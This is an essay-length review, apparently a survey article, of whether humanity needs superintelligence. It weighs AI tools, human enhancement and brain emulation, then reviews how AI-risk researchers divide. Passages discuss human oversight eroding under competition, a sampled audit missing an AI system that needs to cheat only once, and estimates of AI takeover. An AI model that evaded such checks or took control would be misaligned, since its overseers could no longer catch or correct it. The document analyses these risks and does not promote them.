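The proofs also bear on Soares's worry that some problems are too large for human minds. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In this case, humans lacked the right idea but could understand it once a machine found it. They might never have found it alone, and other problems might have no simple answer.

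### Whether intelligence is what is missing

Limited AI tools are a poor substitute for superintelligence if most problems persist because nobody is clever enough to solve them, but a much better one if the delays come mainly from laboratory work, laws and organisations, which a superintelligence would also have to deal with.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that the returns to intelligence in biology are high. He thinks powerful AI could achieve in five to ten years what human biologists would have done in fifty to a hundred. A small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, account for much of the progress in biology, and he thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He imagines the equivalent of a country full of geniuses running in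 a data centre, which would do much more than analyse data for human scientists. It would also direct experiments and invent new methods.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organisations change. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that people can and should keep AI as a tool under their control, without drastic policies like Aguirre's.

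Suppose a new drug takes four years of discovery and laboratory work, followed by eight years of human trials and approval. A machine that finished the first stage instantly would save only a third of the total time, however intelligent it was. Rentosertib has already reached human trials, where patients have to take the drug while doctors wait to see how it affects their lungs.

Amodei recognises this problem, but he thinks intelligence can increasingly find ways around it. Trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work, so detecting the benefit takes many patients. The number needed falls with the square of the effect, so if a drug that works moderately well needs 1,000 patients, one that works twice as well needs about 250. He points to the COVID-19 vaccines, which worked so well that regulators could approve them within months of the start of their trials.

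If drug candidates were better, fewer trials would also fail. If the share of candidates that succeed rose from one in ten to five in ten, patients would get five times as many new drugs from the same number of trials, even if no trial became any shorter. Intelligence could therefore be useful even if trials stay slow. The argument is weaker for ageing and other slow conditions, because a trial with 250 patients may have to follow them for as long as one with 1,000.

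Amodei gives good reasons to expect AI to speed up medicine a great deal, but he doesn't show that this would take a "country of geniuses". Narrower tools might be able to design stronger drugs and predict which ones will fail. If organisations set the pace, as Kapoor and colleagues argue, superintelligence would bring its benefits more slowly than its supporters hope, so people would lose less by waiting for it. Their view has limits, though, because a problem beyond human understanding would remain unsolved however well hospitals and regulators were run.

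The gap between inventing something and building it is even wider for more ambitious technologies. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) discusses the claim that superhuman agents would soon produce near-light-speed spacecraft and molecular nanotechnology, and calls for more thought about what it takes to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that would capture most of a star's energy. Even with a finished design, building one would require moving the material into place.

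### Where helping ends and deciding begins

Byrnes doubts that AI would remain a helper, because he sees no sharp line between an AI that does what people want and one that acts on its own judgement. A system might start by carrying out detailed instructions and end up running a project for reasons its supervisors can't follow. He says supervisors have less real control when they understand less of what the system is doing.

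Competition makes this worse, because people who let their AI make fast decisions for reasons they don't understand will end up with more resources than people who insist on checking. He thinks the typical level of human supervision could quickly fall to zero. He also accuses optimists of inconsistency, since they picture AI helpers under constant supervision when considering safety but working at enormous speed when considering usefulness.

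Aguirre agrees with much of this. He predicts that a chief executive or a general who relies on very capable AI would eventually just click "yes, go ahead". In a footnote to *Engineering the future*, he concedes that greatly increasing any one of his three properties tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous.

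One reader of Byrnes's essay replied that people need to check only the important points in large plans, so a fully autonomous rival would have no real advantage. Drexler likewise sees little competitive pressure to hand *strategic* decisions to machines. This reasoning holds while the AI's work takes much longer than the human review. If an AI needs 100 hours for a project and people spend 5 hours reviewing it, a rival that skips the review finishes only slightly sooner. But if AI becomes a hundred times faster and the review still takes 5 hours, the project takes 1 hour without review and 6 hours with it.

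Another commenter noted that speeding up research thirtyfold requires AI to do at least 97% of the tasks, because anything people still do takes as long as before. Humans might then see only 1% of what the machines did, though they could still monitor the rest with other AI systems, retrain a system that misbehaved, or turn off the server. Checking a random 1% would give them a more than 99% chance of catching a system that cheated 500 times, but only a 1% chance of catching one that needed to cheat just once to cause a disaster.

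The best reply is that competition is a reason to have limits that apply to everyone. A company that keeps people in charge would lose to one that doesn't, but only if the law allows both. Aguirre's cap on how fast AI runs would help keep human checking from becoming the main delay, and strict liability would make it expensive to hand decisions to a system that nobody understood. In a 2026 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, he renewed the call for liability, external guardrails and international cooperation. The law also wouldn't need a sharp natural boundary between helpers and agents, just as road speed limits work even though no particular speed separates safe driving from dangerous driving.

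This reply is convincing only if the major powers all accept the limits and can enforce them. Byrnes thinks that, with the right algorithms, human-level AI could probably run on a single consumer graphics chip. If someone finds those algorithms, controlling large computers will no longer be enough. Governments would then have to restrict research, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, or confiscate graphics cards from people's homes.

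## Enhanced human minds as another route

Some researchers who fear AI would rather increase human intelligence than give people better tools. They would use genetics, brain implants or a working copy of a human brain on a computer. They propose two quite different roles for the enhanced minds.

Enhanced human minds could replace superintelligence or serve as a stepping stone to it. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent years on alignment research at MIRI, makes the case for replacement in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), where HIA stands for human intelligence amplification. He argues that nobody would need to gamble on AGI if millions of geniuses were already curing cancer and ageing. In the stepping-stone role, enhanced people would work out how to align a superintelligence, and humanity would then build one. Only replacement could therefore give us reason to think we can do without superintelligence.

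Yudkowsky and Soares mainly want smarter humans as a step towards solving AI alignment. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they compare alignment researchers to alchemists, who couldn't tell real knowledge of how to make gold from a clever-sounding theory. Humanity survived the alchemists' mistakes, but it might not survive a mistaken theory of alignment. Some people can get a hard problem right without repeated failures to guide them, as Einstein did when he worked out general relativity from faint evidence, long before anyone could compare clocks on satellites. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein would notice when they were fooling themselves. They trust such people more than an AI because humans come "pre-aligned", with much the same emotions and motives as everyone else.

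Enhancement might also have some value as a replacement for superhuman AI. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that people would have much less excuse for rushing to build superhuman AI if science and medicine were advancing very quickly. MIRI also suggested in 2024 that enhancement could bring many of the near-term benefits of an aligned AGI.

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Benson-Tilsen says he wants many people with an IQ seven standard deviations above average, or about 205. If IQ follows a bell curve, roughly eight people alive today would be at least six standard deviations above average, and there would be only about a 1% chance that anyone was at least seven above.

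### Choosing and editing genes

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation can already use genetic tests to choose between embryos. A laboratory reads each embryo's DNA and adds up the small effects of many variants to give a score. Benson-Tilsen notes in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) that companies already sell this screening to parents who want to lower their children's risk of disease.

The gain in IQ depends on how far the parents can raise the score and how well it predicts intelligence. If they raise it by *s* standard deviations, and it explains a share *R*² of the differences in IQ between people, the expected gain is:

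15 × *s* × √*R*²

Existing polygenic scores explain a little over 12% of the differences in IQ between people. Benson-Tilsen calculates that raising such a score by ten standard deviations would add about 50 IQ points. Picking the best of ten embryos raises it by only about 1.1 standard deviations, because siblings share many genetic variants. The table applies the formula to both cases, and to more accurate scores that nobody has yet produced.

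| Share of IQ differences the score explains | Gain from picking the best of ten embryos | Gain from raising the score by ten standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 6 points | 52 points |
| 25% | 8 points | 75 points |
| 50% | 12 points | 106 points |

Embryo selection is therefore a weak method, and six points is probably too high an estimate, because these scores predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers. Large gains require a genome that ordinary reproduction would almost never produce. Scientists might create one by editing a stem cell in many places, or by growing sperm-like or egg-like cells in a dish, keeping the best and repeating the process. Benson-Tilsen thinks the second method could cost very roughly $100,000 and take a few months once someone develops it.

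A cell also carries chemical marks that control which genes are active. The main obstacle is that nobody knows how to give a laboratory-made cell the marks it needs to grow into a healthy baby. The formula also assumes that the effects of the variants keep adding up far beyond anyone who has ever lived. Even if they do, an average genome plus 50 points gives an IQ of 150, well short of Benson-Tilsen's target. Reaching that target from an average genome would take a score about as good as the one in the bottom row.

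A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area* (2026) estimated that an enhanced child would need 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. Benson-Tilsen said 15 to 20, since the mathematician John von Neumann was making significant contributions by about age 20. Yudkowsky and Soares think a large number of such researchers would still need years or decades to solve alignment. If the genetics takes 10 years, growing up takes 20 and the research takes another 20, this route would take 50 years. At the death rate Bostrom assumes, about 70% of the people now alive would be dead by then.

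AI more capable than any human will probably arrive before then. MIRI's staff write in *The Problem* that they would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore say that enhancement cannot save anyone unless governments first halt AI development, and Benson-Tilsen also puts a halt first.

He still thinks hurrying is worthwhile. He guesses that getting enhanced researchers in 40 years instead of 50 would lower existential risk by about one percentage point, even if AGI will probably arrive within 15 years. That figure would follow, for example, from a 2% chance that a fatal AI arrives during that decade and a 50% chance that the researchers would have prevented it.

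Editing the brain cells of adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. But it would require changing an enormous number of cells, whereas a commenter in *What does LessWrong/EA think of human intelligence* thinks a few hundred edits to a single embryonic cell could produce a genius. Many of the relevant genes are also no longer active in adults, and the editing tools damage DNA. Benson-Tilsen optimistically puts the maximum gain at two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points.

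### Wiring brains to computers and to each other

A brain implant reads signals from neurons through electrodes, and some implants can also send signals back. People with paralysis already use implants to type and move a cursor. For healthy people, though, an implant has to improve on keyboards and screens. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* (*If Anyone Builds It*) that a screen already delivers information to the brain in a form it handles well. To do much better, an implant would have to add knowledge or skills directly to the brain, and nobody understands how the brain stores them.

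Benson-Tilsen has more hope for connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue, because neurons can already use signals from other neurons. Extra links between distant parts of one brain might help a person think. He guesses that a major effect would require more than a million connections, while current implants provide fewer than ten thousand. Engineers can't simply add more electrodes, because the existing ones kill more neurons than they record.

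Linking two people's brains might take only about a hundredth as many connections, so he thinks it will probably be feasible soon. He is less sure that it would help them solve harder problems rather than just exchange thoughts faster. A working implant would save decades by helping researchers who are already adults, but nobody has a credible estimate of how many IQ points it would add.

### Copying a brain onto a computer

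Whole brain emulation means running a copy of a brain on a computer in enough detail that it behaves like the original for the same internal reasons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) contrasts this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer very well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

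To make an emulation, scientists would record a living brain's activity, preserve the brain after death, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them. Software would map every neuron and connection from the photographs, and people would correct its mistakes. Programmers would then build a model that fits both the map and the recordings.

In March 2026, the company Eon Systems demonstrated a 139,255-neuron copy of a fruit fly's brain controlling a simulated body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes the simulated fly walking, turning and grooming its antennae. The copy cannot form memories because nothing in the model lets it learn. An emulated scientist who could not form memories would be no use for research. That September, Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map*, announced a map of a male fly's brain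 and central nervous system.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the simulated fly. The largest piece of human brain that Zanichelli and colleagues found mapped down to individual connections was about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. People had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Images of an entire human brain would fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives.

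Costs have fallen quickly, however. Mapping one neuron cost about $16,500 in the first worm project and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* shows the price approaching $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce the total to $86 billion.

Much of this saving comes from AI. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and paying people to correct the tracing another $7–21 billion. Newer AI methods make far fewer errors, so they need much less correction. Limited AI tools could therefore speed up this route, although AI can't remove the physical work. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that the chemical preparation alone would take several weeks, and that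 scanning a brain in a month instead of a year would take twelve times as much equipment.

A researcher quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute says that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. Scientists also need to know how the neurons behave, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of mammals to remain very incomplete, so scientists would have to learn from small animals how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure. A new Stanford project plans to spend five years collecting data to train a model of the human brain, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. A model that only reproduced the recordings would be closer to the diary model than to an emulation.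 Any date for a human emulation is a guess, but decades seem more likely than years unless AI greatly speeds up the research.

The first emulation of a human brain would be no cleverer than the person it copied. But if it ran a hundred times faster than a biological brain, it could do a century of thinking in a year. Its makers could also run as many copies as their computers could support, and they could experiment on it, for example by adding more neurons than a skull could hold.

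Benson-Tilsen thinks these advantages make emulation the riskiest of the methods. A partial success could be a breakthrough in AGI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that any project good enough to produce a useful human emulation would first produce powerful partial ones. Benson-Tilsen also worries that the copy's values might differ from the original's, because the deeper parts of the brain, which matter most for values, would be harder to model accurately.

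Readers of MIRI's strategy debated whether even a perfect copy of a human mind would be safe. One imagined a kind person who is enhanced to superintelligence, runs for millions of subjective years, and accidentally destroys everyone in a physics experiment. Another replied that such a capable mind should also be much better at avoiding mistakes, and suggested copying many people and enhancing them together so that no one of them could dominate.

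### Slow brains and fast machines

Steven Byrnes accepts enhancement as an intermediate step but doubts that it could be the long-term outcome. In *Four visions of Transformative AI success*, he argues that even the most enhanced biological brain would have a limited number of slow neurons, so it would fall far short of the best possible machine. That gap doesn't matter if the enhanced people only have to solve alignment before anyone builds that machine. If they are supposed to replace it, somebody has to stop anyone from building it.

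A ban on superintelligence therefore needs to last for decades if enhanced humans are a stepping stone to an aligned one, and for as long as people want human brains to stay in charge if enhanced humans are a replacement for it. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that enhanced humans could not compete with a superintelligence. They compare the idea to building a cyborg horse with 1908 technology and racing it against a Model T Ford.

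Enhancement could also make a ban harder to enforce. Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2*, which looks for ways his own proposal might backfire, distinguishes huge training runs from theoretical research. Training runs require data centres that governments can find. Theoretical research depends more on difficult ideas, which very clever people are best at supplying, and they can do it at home on an ordinary computer. Meanwhile, most of the adults who write and enforce the rules would have been born too early for genetic enhancement.

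He thinks the benefits probably outweigh this danger. Smarter people might see more easily that AI could kill them, and AI researchers might find it harder to dismiss warnings from large numbers of people who were plainly smarter than they were. He also argues briefly that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AI, and that today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the safest one, so making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk. The claim about less intelligent people needs more support than he gives it, because they might have taken centuries longer to build a dangerous AI, or never come close.

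### Is superintelligence still necessary?

If enhancing people is only a step toward building a superintelligence, it affects when humanity should build one and who should do it, but not whether a good future requires one. If enhanced people are meant to replace a superintelligence, whether a good future still requires one depends on how far the enhancement goes.

Suppose that one birth in a hundred gets the 50-point gain, starting from an average genome, so that each of these children has an IQ of about 150. Roughly one person in 2,300 already reaches that level, or about 3.5 million people alive today. This would add about 1.3 million a year, enough to double their number in under three years, but all of them would be within the existing human range. If they grow up to cure ageing and keep the peace, humanity will reach a common-sense utopia without needing a superintelligence of any kind.

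Suppose engineers emulate one brilliant scientist and run ten thousand copies at a thousand times human speed. Together, the copies do ten million years of thinking every year. Each could spend a subjective century mastering a different field, which would take about five weeks, and then teach the others. Even if the original scientist could have had any one of their thoughts, the group would soon far exceed the best humans in nearly every field. Bostrom's definition allows a network of machines to count as one intellect, so the group is a superintelligence, and Byrnes accordingly classes emulations with autonomous AI instead of with enhanced brains. If a good future depends on these copies, it doesn't require anyone to design an artificial mind from scratch, but it is still consistent with the broader claim that *some greater-than-human intelligence is necessary, artificial or not*.

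Benson-Tilsen's people with IQs of 205 would fall between the two examples. They would surpass everyone alive at the kinds of problems on IQ tests, but each would have one body and need sleep, and they might be no better at diplomacy or writing novels than the best people today. They would probably not be superintelligent. If a good future required people like them and nothing more, the restated claim would be true and the original would be false.

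Soares was already arguing for the restated claim. His scenario without superintelligence also rules out radically more intelligent brains, so we can learn little from his odds about how well enhanced humans would do. His argument about working memory also applies whether or not a mind is artificial. An emulation with enough added neurons could perhaps keep a million things in mind, but a person with an IQ of 150 might manage only a few more than the rest of us. Enhancement within the human range is therefore a plausible way to reach the lower bars without superintelligence, but it does little to answer Soares's argument about the highest one.

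### Consent, fairness and power

An embryo can't agree to enhancement. Benson-Tilsen replies that parents could also choose genes that make the child exceptionally healthy and sane. This would be good for the child, but it doesn't address the worry about creating someone to do a job. That worry is most serious when enhancement is meant as a stepping stone to aligned superintelligence, because the plan relies on enough of the children choosing to work on alignment when they might prefer other careers. The children could have much more freedom if enhancement were a replacement for superintelligence, since a society with many more highly capable people would benefit whatever careers they chose.

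Others fear that enhancement would create a genetic upper class. At $100,000 a child, the programme in the first example would cost about $130 billion a year, and most families could not pay for it themselves. Benson-Tilsen wants the technology to be cheap, legal and open to everyone. He argues that a small group with sole access might escape the control of the majority, whereas wide access would strengthen the majority too.

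The commenter titotal answered that Benson-Tilsen won't control how people use enhancement. If Bulgarians adopted it and Romanians banned it, titotal expects that Bulgarians would come to treat Romanians as inferior, as groups who believed in their own genetic superiority have done throughout history. Benson-Tilsen replied that the enhanced children would vary so much, and come from so many backgrounds, that no clear line would separate them from anyone else. This reply is more convincing within a country where everyone has access than between two countries that made opposite choices.

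Another commenter, huw, regards the proposal as a form of eugenics and objects to discussing it on the effective altruism movement's forum. In huw's view, such discussions damage the movement's work and credibility in global health, and drive away people from racial groups that have suffered oppression and genocide linked to eugenics. Benson-Tilsen opposes paying particular kinds of people to have or not have children, and wants individual parents to make the decisions. This separates his proposal from the state eugenics of the past, but parents who make similar choices could still put strong pressure on those who refuse. Benson-Tilsen guesses that about 45% of the public support using the technology to prevent disease and 30% support using it to raise intelligence.

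Enhanced people might also seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares would start with people who are visibly altruistic, enhance them slowly and have them work within a carefully designed institution. That might work for a small team of adults. It would be much harder if enhancement were open to everyone, because nobody can check whether an embryo is altruistic, and Benson-Tilsen thinks that restricting enhancement to the morally good would be impractical and unfair.

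Emulation raises a different problem, because the copies might be people. A reader of Schons's essay for Asimov Press asked whether a sufficiently faithful emulation would deserve the same protections as a biological human. Schons shared the intuition and said researchers would have to face such questions as emulations became more sophisticated. If that intuition is right, the ten thousand copies of the scientist would be ten thousand people whom somebody else could pause, edit or delete. The scientist's consent before the scan would not be enough, because any copy could later change its mind.

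## How AI-risk researchers divide on the question

Soares thinks the best futures need superintelligence, while Aguirre thinks AI tools could provide most of what people want. Nobody seems to have counted how many researchers agree with each. The main surveys cover when very capable machines will arrive and how people should handle the danger, but not whether humanity could have a good future without them. Most of the other evidence is researchers' opinions about *when* to build superintelligence, which readers easily mistake for opinions about whether we need it.

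### Byrnes's four visions

In his 2024 essay *Four visions of Transformative AI success*, Steven Byrnes sorted people who work on AI safety by the kind of future they are aiming for. The essay covers any AI powerful enough to transform the world, a broader category than superintelligence. He warns that the four visions are caricatures.

| Vision | Whom Byrnes places there | Does it lead to superintelligence? |
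|---|---|---|
| Helper AIs that do what people ask | Most people at companies that build language models, Paul Christiano, the funder Open Philanthropy, and probably most safety researchers who focus on machine learning | Usually, at a later stage |
| Autonomous AIs that do what they think best | Byrnes himself, people working on brain emulation, and a few who want AI to follow humanity's extrapolated wishes | Yes |
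| Enhanced biological brains | Ray Kurzweil, Neuralink, and MIRI, which sees them as a stepping stone | Yes, either directly or as the next step |
| Not building it | Campaign groups such as Pause AI | Later for some, never for others |

Byrnes thinks the helper vision has the most supporters among technical researchers. He describes two versions. In the less common one, people keep their helpers permanently, as they might keep Aguirre's tools. In the more common one, the helpers solve alignment and improve governments, and humanity then moves on to something else, often autonomous AI. If Byrnes is right, most of these researchers expect somebody to eventually build a superintelligence.

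Researchers who work on autonomous AI may expect it to be built without thinking humanity needs it, so their choice of work doesn't show where they stand. Byrnes works on autonomous AI but has mixed feelings about it. He dislikes the idea of creating a new intelligent species when most people don't want one, and he worries that everything would depend on the machines having good values. He works on it partly because he thinks it will probably happen whether or not it is a good idea.

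Byrnes calls the people who oppose building transformative AI an "uneasy coalition" of those who say "never" and those who say "not yet". The second group mostly wants more time to solve alignment, and Byrnes sympathises with them, other things being equal. He would be glad if transformative AI arrived in 17 years instead of 11, but somebody would still have to use the extra time to work out a plan.

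Byrnes thinks stopping forever is "crazy", and asks how anyone could know now which AI policies will make sense in 50 years, let alone 50,000. This uncertainty is a good reason not to make a permanent commitment, but it is an equally good reason not to be certain today that humanity must build a superintelligence one day. Separately, Byrnes wants a superintelligence because he thinks a friendly one would be great, and he cites Soares's essay on this point.

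A few people want superintelligence but don't much mind whether it is aligned. Byrnes puts the AI researchers Jürgen Schmidhuber and Rich Sutton in this group. He says they expect machines to succeed humans, think that's fine, and are trying only to make it happen as soon as possible. One reader found it strange that people treat this as another interesting disagreement, when nobody would give the same hearing to someone who wanted a single ethnic group to die out.

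Readers also questioned how well the categories fit. One pointed out that Christiano thinks transformative AI will probably not look much like today's language models, although Byrnes lists such a resemblance as a typical assumption of the helper camp. Another hoped for a mixture in which partly aligned tools would help police dangerous AI while people worked on better alignment or enhanced their own brains. Byrnes knows the field well, but he gives no numbers for any of the groups.

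### The snapshots

Rob Bensinger came closest to asking this question directly. In December 2023, he published a form inviting people to give a probability for each of about a dozen statements (Bensinger, 2023, *AI Views Snapshots*). He was tired of Twitter arguments about who was a "doomer" and who was an "accelerationist", and wanted people to make more concrete claims.

Most of the statements concern "STEM+ AI", meaning AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. They cover when it will arrive, whether it will disempower humanity, whether governments will handle the risk reasonably, and whether technical research is more useful than policy work. One statement, about sufficiency, is that humanity could in principle, with enough technical knowledge, build vastly superhuman AIs that reliably produce very good outcomes. Another is close to a claim of necessity: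 "It would be an unprecedentedly huge tragedy if we never built STEM+ AI."

Someone can agree with that last statement without thinking that superintelligence is necessary. Suppose you think a future without it would be worth half as much as a future with it. You could reasonably call the loss of the other half the greatest tragedy in history and still expect billions of people to live wonderful lives. Disagreement is stronger evidence of what someone thinks, because a person who thought no good future was possible without STEM+ AI would be unlikely to deny that never building it would be a tragedy.

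Three replies show how differently people approached the question.

Audrey Tang, then a government minister in Taiwan, wrote that it would be fine if humanity collectively decided not to build STEM+ AI, meaning AI that is better at science than the best human scientists. Tang also thought that such AI would exist by 2035 but not by 2100, which one reader took for a mistake. Tang meant that by 2100, AI that connects people to each other would have helped human scientists improve so much that machines would no longer be better than the best of them. Another reader found this "extremely wild", because humans would presumably just slow the machines down.

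A second commenter thought that never building superintelligence would mean an early death for every human who will ever live. They expected drugs and gene editing to add some years, but thought medicine was too complicated for human brains to prevent every cause of death, so nobody would live to 2,000. This is close to Bostrom's argument about people alive today, but also covers every future generation.

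The third reply contains two answers, one for each time horizon. Ignoring the long term, the commenter put the chance of an unprecedented tragedy at no more than 40% and thought people would probably muddle along, as they have with less nuclear power than they might have had. Over the long term, the commenter agreed that it would be an unprecedented tragedy. The two answers differ only in how far ahead the commenter was looking, so people who give opposite answers may be considering different time horizons rather than disagreeing.

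Bensinger called the form a conversation starter, and its replies are not a reliable measure of opinion in the field. The people who filled it in mostly follow him on Twitter or read LessWrong, and chose to share their answers. If 40% of a thousand researchers thought superintelligence was necessary, and 15% of them replied but only 5% of the others did, there would be sixty replies from the first group and thirty from the second. A minority view would then appear to have the support of two-thirds of the field.

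Some of the wording is also hard to interpret. One statement says that if AI wipes out humanity and colonises the universe, the future will go about as well as if humanity had survived, or better. One reader gave the example of someone who thinks an AI-only future has a 1% chance of being great and a human future has a 40% chance, with both otherwise mediocre. It is unclear whether that person should answer 1%, the chance that the AI-only future is great, or about 60%, the 
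approximate chance that both futures are mediocre and so equally good.

### What the surveys asked

In the largest survey, run by the research group AI Impacts in October 2023, Korzekwa and colleagues collected predictions from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. On average, they gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047. They gave the same chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116, 69 years later.

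A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, so it is odd that the two dates are 69 years apart. The wording seems to have made a large difference. I expect wording would matter even more in a question about whether superintelligence is "necessary" for "flourishing", since these questions were about fairly concrete events.

A more recent survey did cover whether to halt AGI research. It accompanied a report on the future of AI research from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), which includes a chapter on AGI. According to The Decoder, 475 people responded, 67% of them academics and 53% in North America. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*, which appears to describe the same survey, reports that a small but notable share would halt AGI research until people could fully control such systems. Most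 either didn't support a halt or thought that nobody could enforce one.

That majority groups people who would love to halt AGI research but consider it hopeless with people who want to go as fast as possible. The minority is just as hard to interpret, because a halt until people can control AGI is a delay, and its supporters might want AGI very much. Most AI researchers don't specialise in risk, so the survey is weak evidence about those who do.

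*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with people who work in AI safety. When asked how the field might prevent disaster, they talked mostly about technical solutions, a safety mindset among AI researchers, sensible regulation and a more fundamental science of AI. People could want all of these whether or not they thought we needed superintelligence.

When asked about mistakes in the field, several interviewees said the field had put people off by pushing weird or extreme views. Researchers who agree have a reason not to mention star-sized minds and distant galaxies in public, so Soares's view may have more private support than public statements suggest, although nobody has measured this.

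### Why signing the 2025 statement doesn't mean "never"

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a short Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to stay in place at least until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can do it safely and keep control (quoted in plex, 2025, *Statement on Superintelligence*), as well as strong public support for going ahead. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

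The statement makes both conditions necessary for lifting the prohibition, but not sufficient. Signing it commits people to opposing the development of superintelligence for now, but not to a view on whether it should ever be built. Someone who never wants superintelligence can sign, and can keep opposing it even if scientists and the public come to accept it. Someone who hopes to see a safe superintelligence in ten years can also sign, as can someone who agrees with all of Soares's essay.

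News coverage can easily obscure the condition on the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) explains in its first sentence that the ban would last until people can deploy the technology safely, but the headline omits this.

Even the signatories describe the statement differently. One, writing in Asia Times, calls it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". The computer scientist Stuart Russell says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio discusses what people must do to "safely advance toward superintelligence", which suggests he is at least open to reaching it.

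Other signatories do reject the need for superintelligence. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore both call it "completely unnecessary", and the actor Stephen Fry says there is "simply no need" for it if people want to get the most from AI. Harari's reason, much like Aguirre's, is that controllable tools would deliver AI's benefits more safely and reliably.

None of these three is an AI researcher. Bengio and Russell, who are, talk about conditions and don't say that superintelligence is unnecessary. A few quotations in a press release can't show that this pattern holds among all the signatories.

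The institute also published a poll of Americans, in which 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current, unregulated pace of development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because people who don't support an unregulated race might support a regulated one, or have no opinion.

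### Two camps that don't match the question

On the same day, Tegmark asked in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* whether people wanted to "race to superintelligence safely" or not to race at all. He said the first camp usually considers superintelligence inevitable, so it wants its own company or country to build it first. The second camp fears extinction, tyranny or a loss of control.

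Several readers disliked being asked to take sides, and *Plan 1 and Plan 2* called the framing counterproductive. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the person who shared Tegmark's post concluded that most of the movement, and most of its money and influence, was in the racing camp, and so no longer really identified with the movement. This person gave no count and asked readers for counterexamples.

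We can't infer whether researchers think superintelligence is necessary from their position on the race to build it. Soares strongly opposes the race, but thinks we would lose most of the future's value if we gave up on superintelligence. A researcher at an AI company might believe that humanity would do perfectly well without superintelligence, but that someone will build it anyway and it should be someone careful.

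### The arguments of late 2026

By November 2026, some researchers thought superintelligence might be months away, and they argued mainly about whether to slow down. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down, and put the risk of an AI takeover during that year at around 10%. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. He wanted AI companies to pause progress on algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft.

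He reasons that a company with poor security can't safely slow down later. If China could steal a half-finished superintelligence, the company would feel pressure to keep going even when it saw its models going wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, adds that the pause should last until alignment is ready, and summarises Christiano as seeing a 50% chance of disaster if development continues at full speed.

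Christiano hopes that AIs will work out how to align superintelligence while they are rapidly improving, so his proposal is a "not yet". But we can't infer from it what he thinks of a future without superintelligence. If he expected somebody to build superintelligence, he would need a plan for aligning it even if he thought we could do without it.

The same is true of a debate that Patel hosted later that month between Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel (2026) says in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that they disagreed mainly about the chance that AI will rapidly improve itself and surpass every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at about 20%. Kokotajlo thinks misaligned AIs will probably take control within a couple of years unless somebody slows the companies down substantially,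 while Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

They also disagreed about how well AIs would treat people after becoming far more numerous and capable. Both points matter greatly in deciding when to build superintelligence. But if Kokotajlo persuaded Erdil that the chance was 60%, Erdil might want a pause much sooner without changing his mind about how good a future without superintelligence could be.

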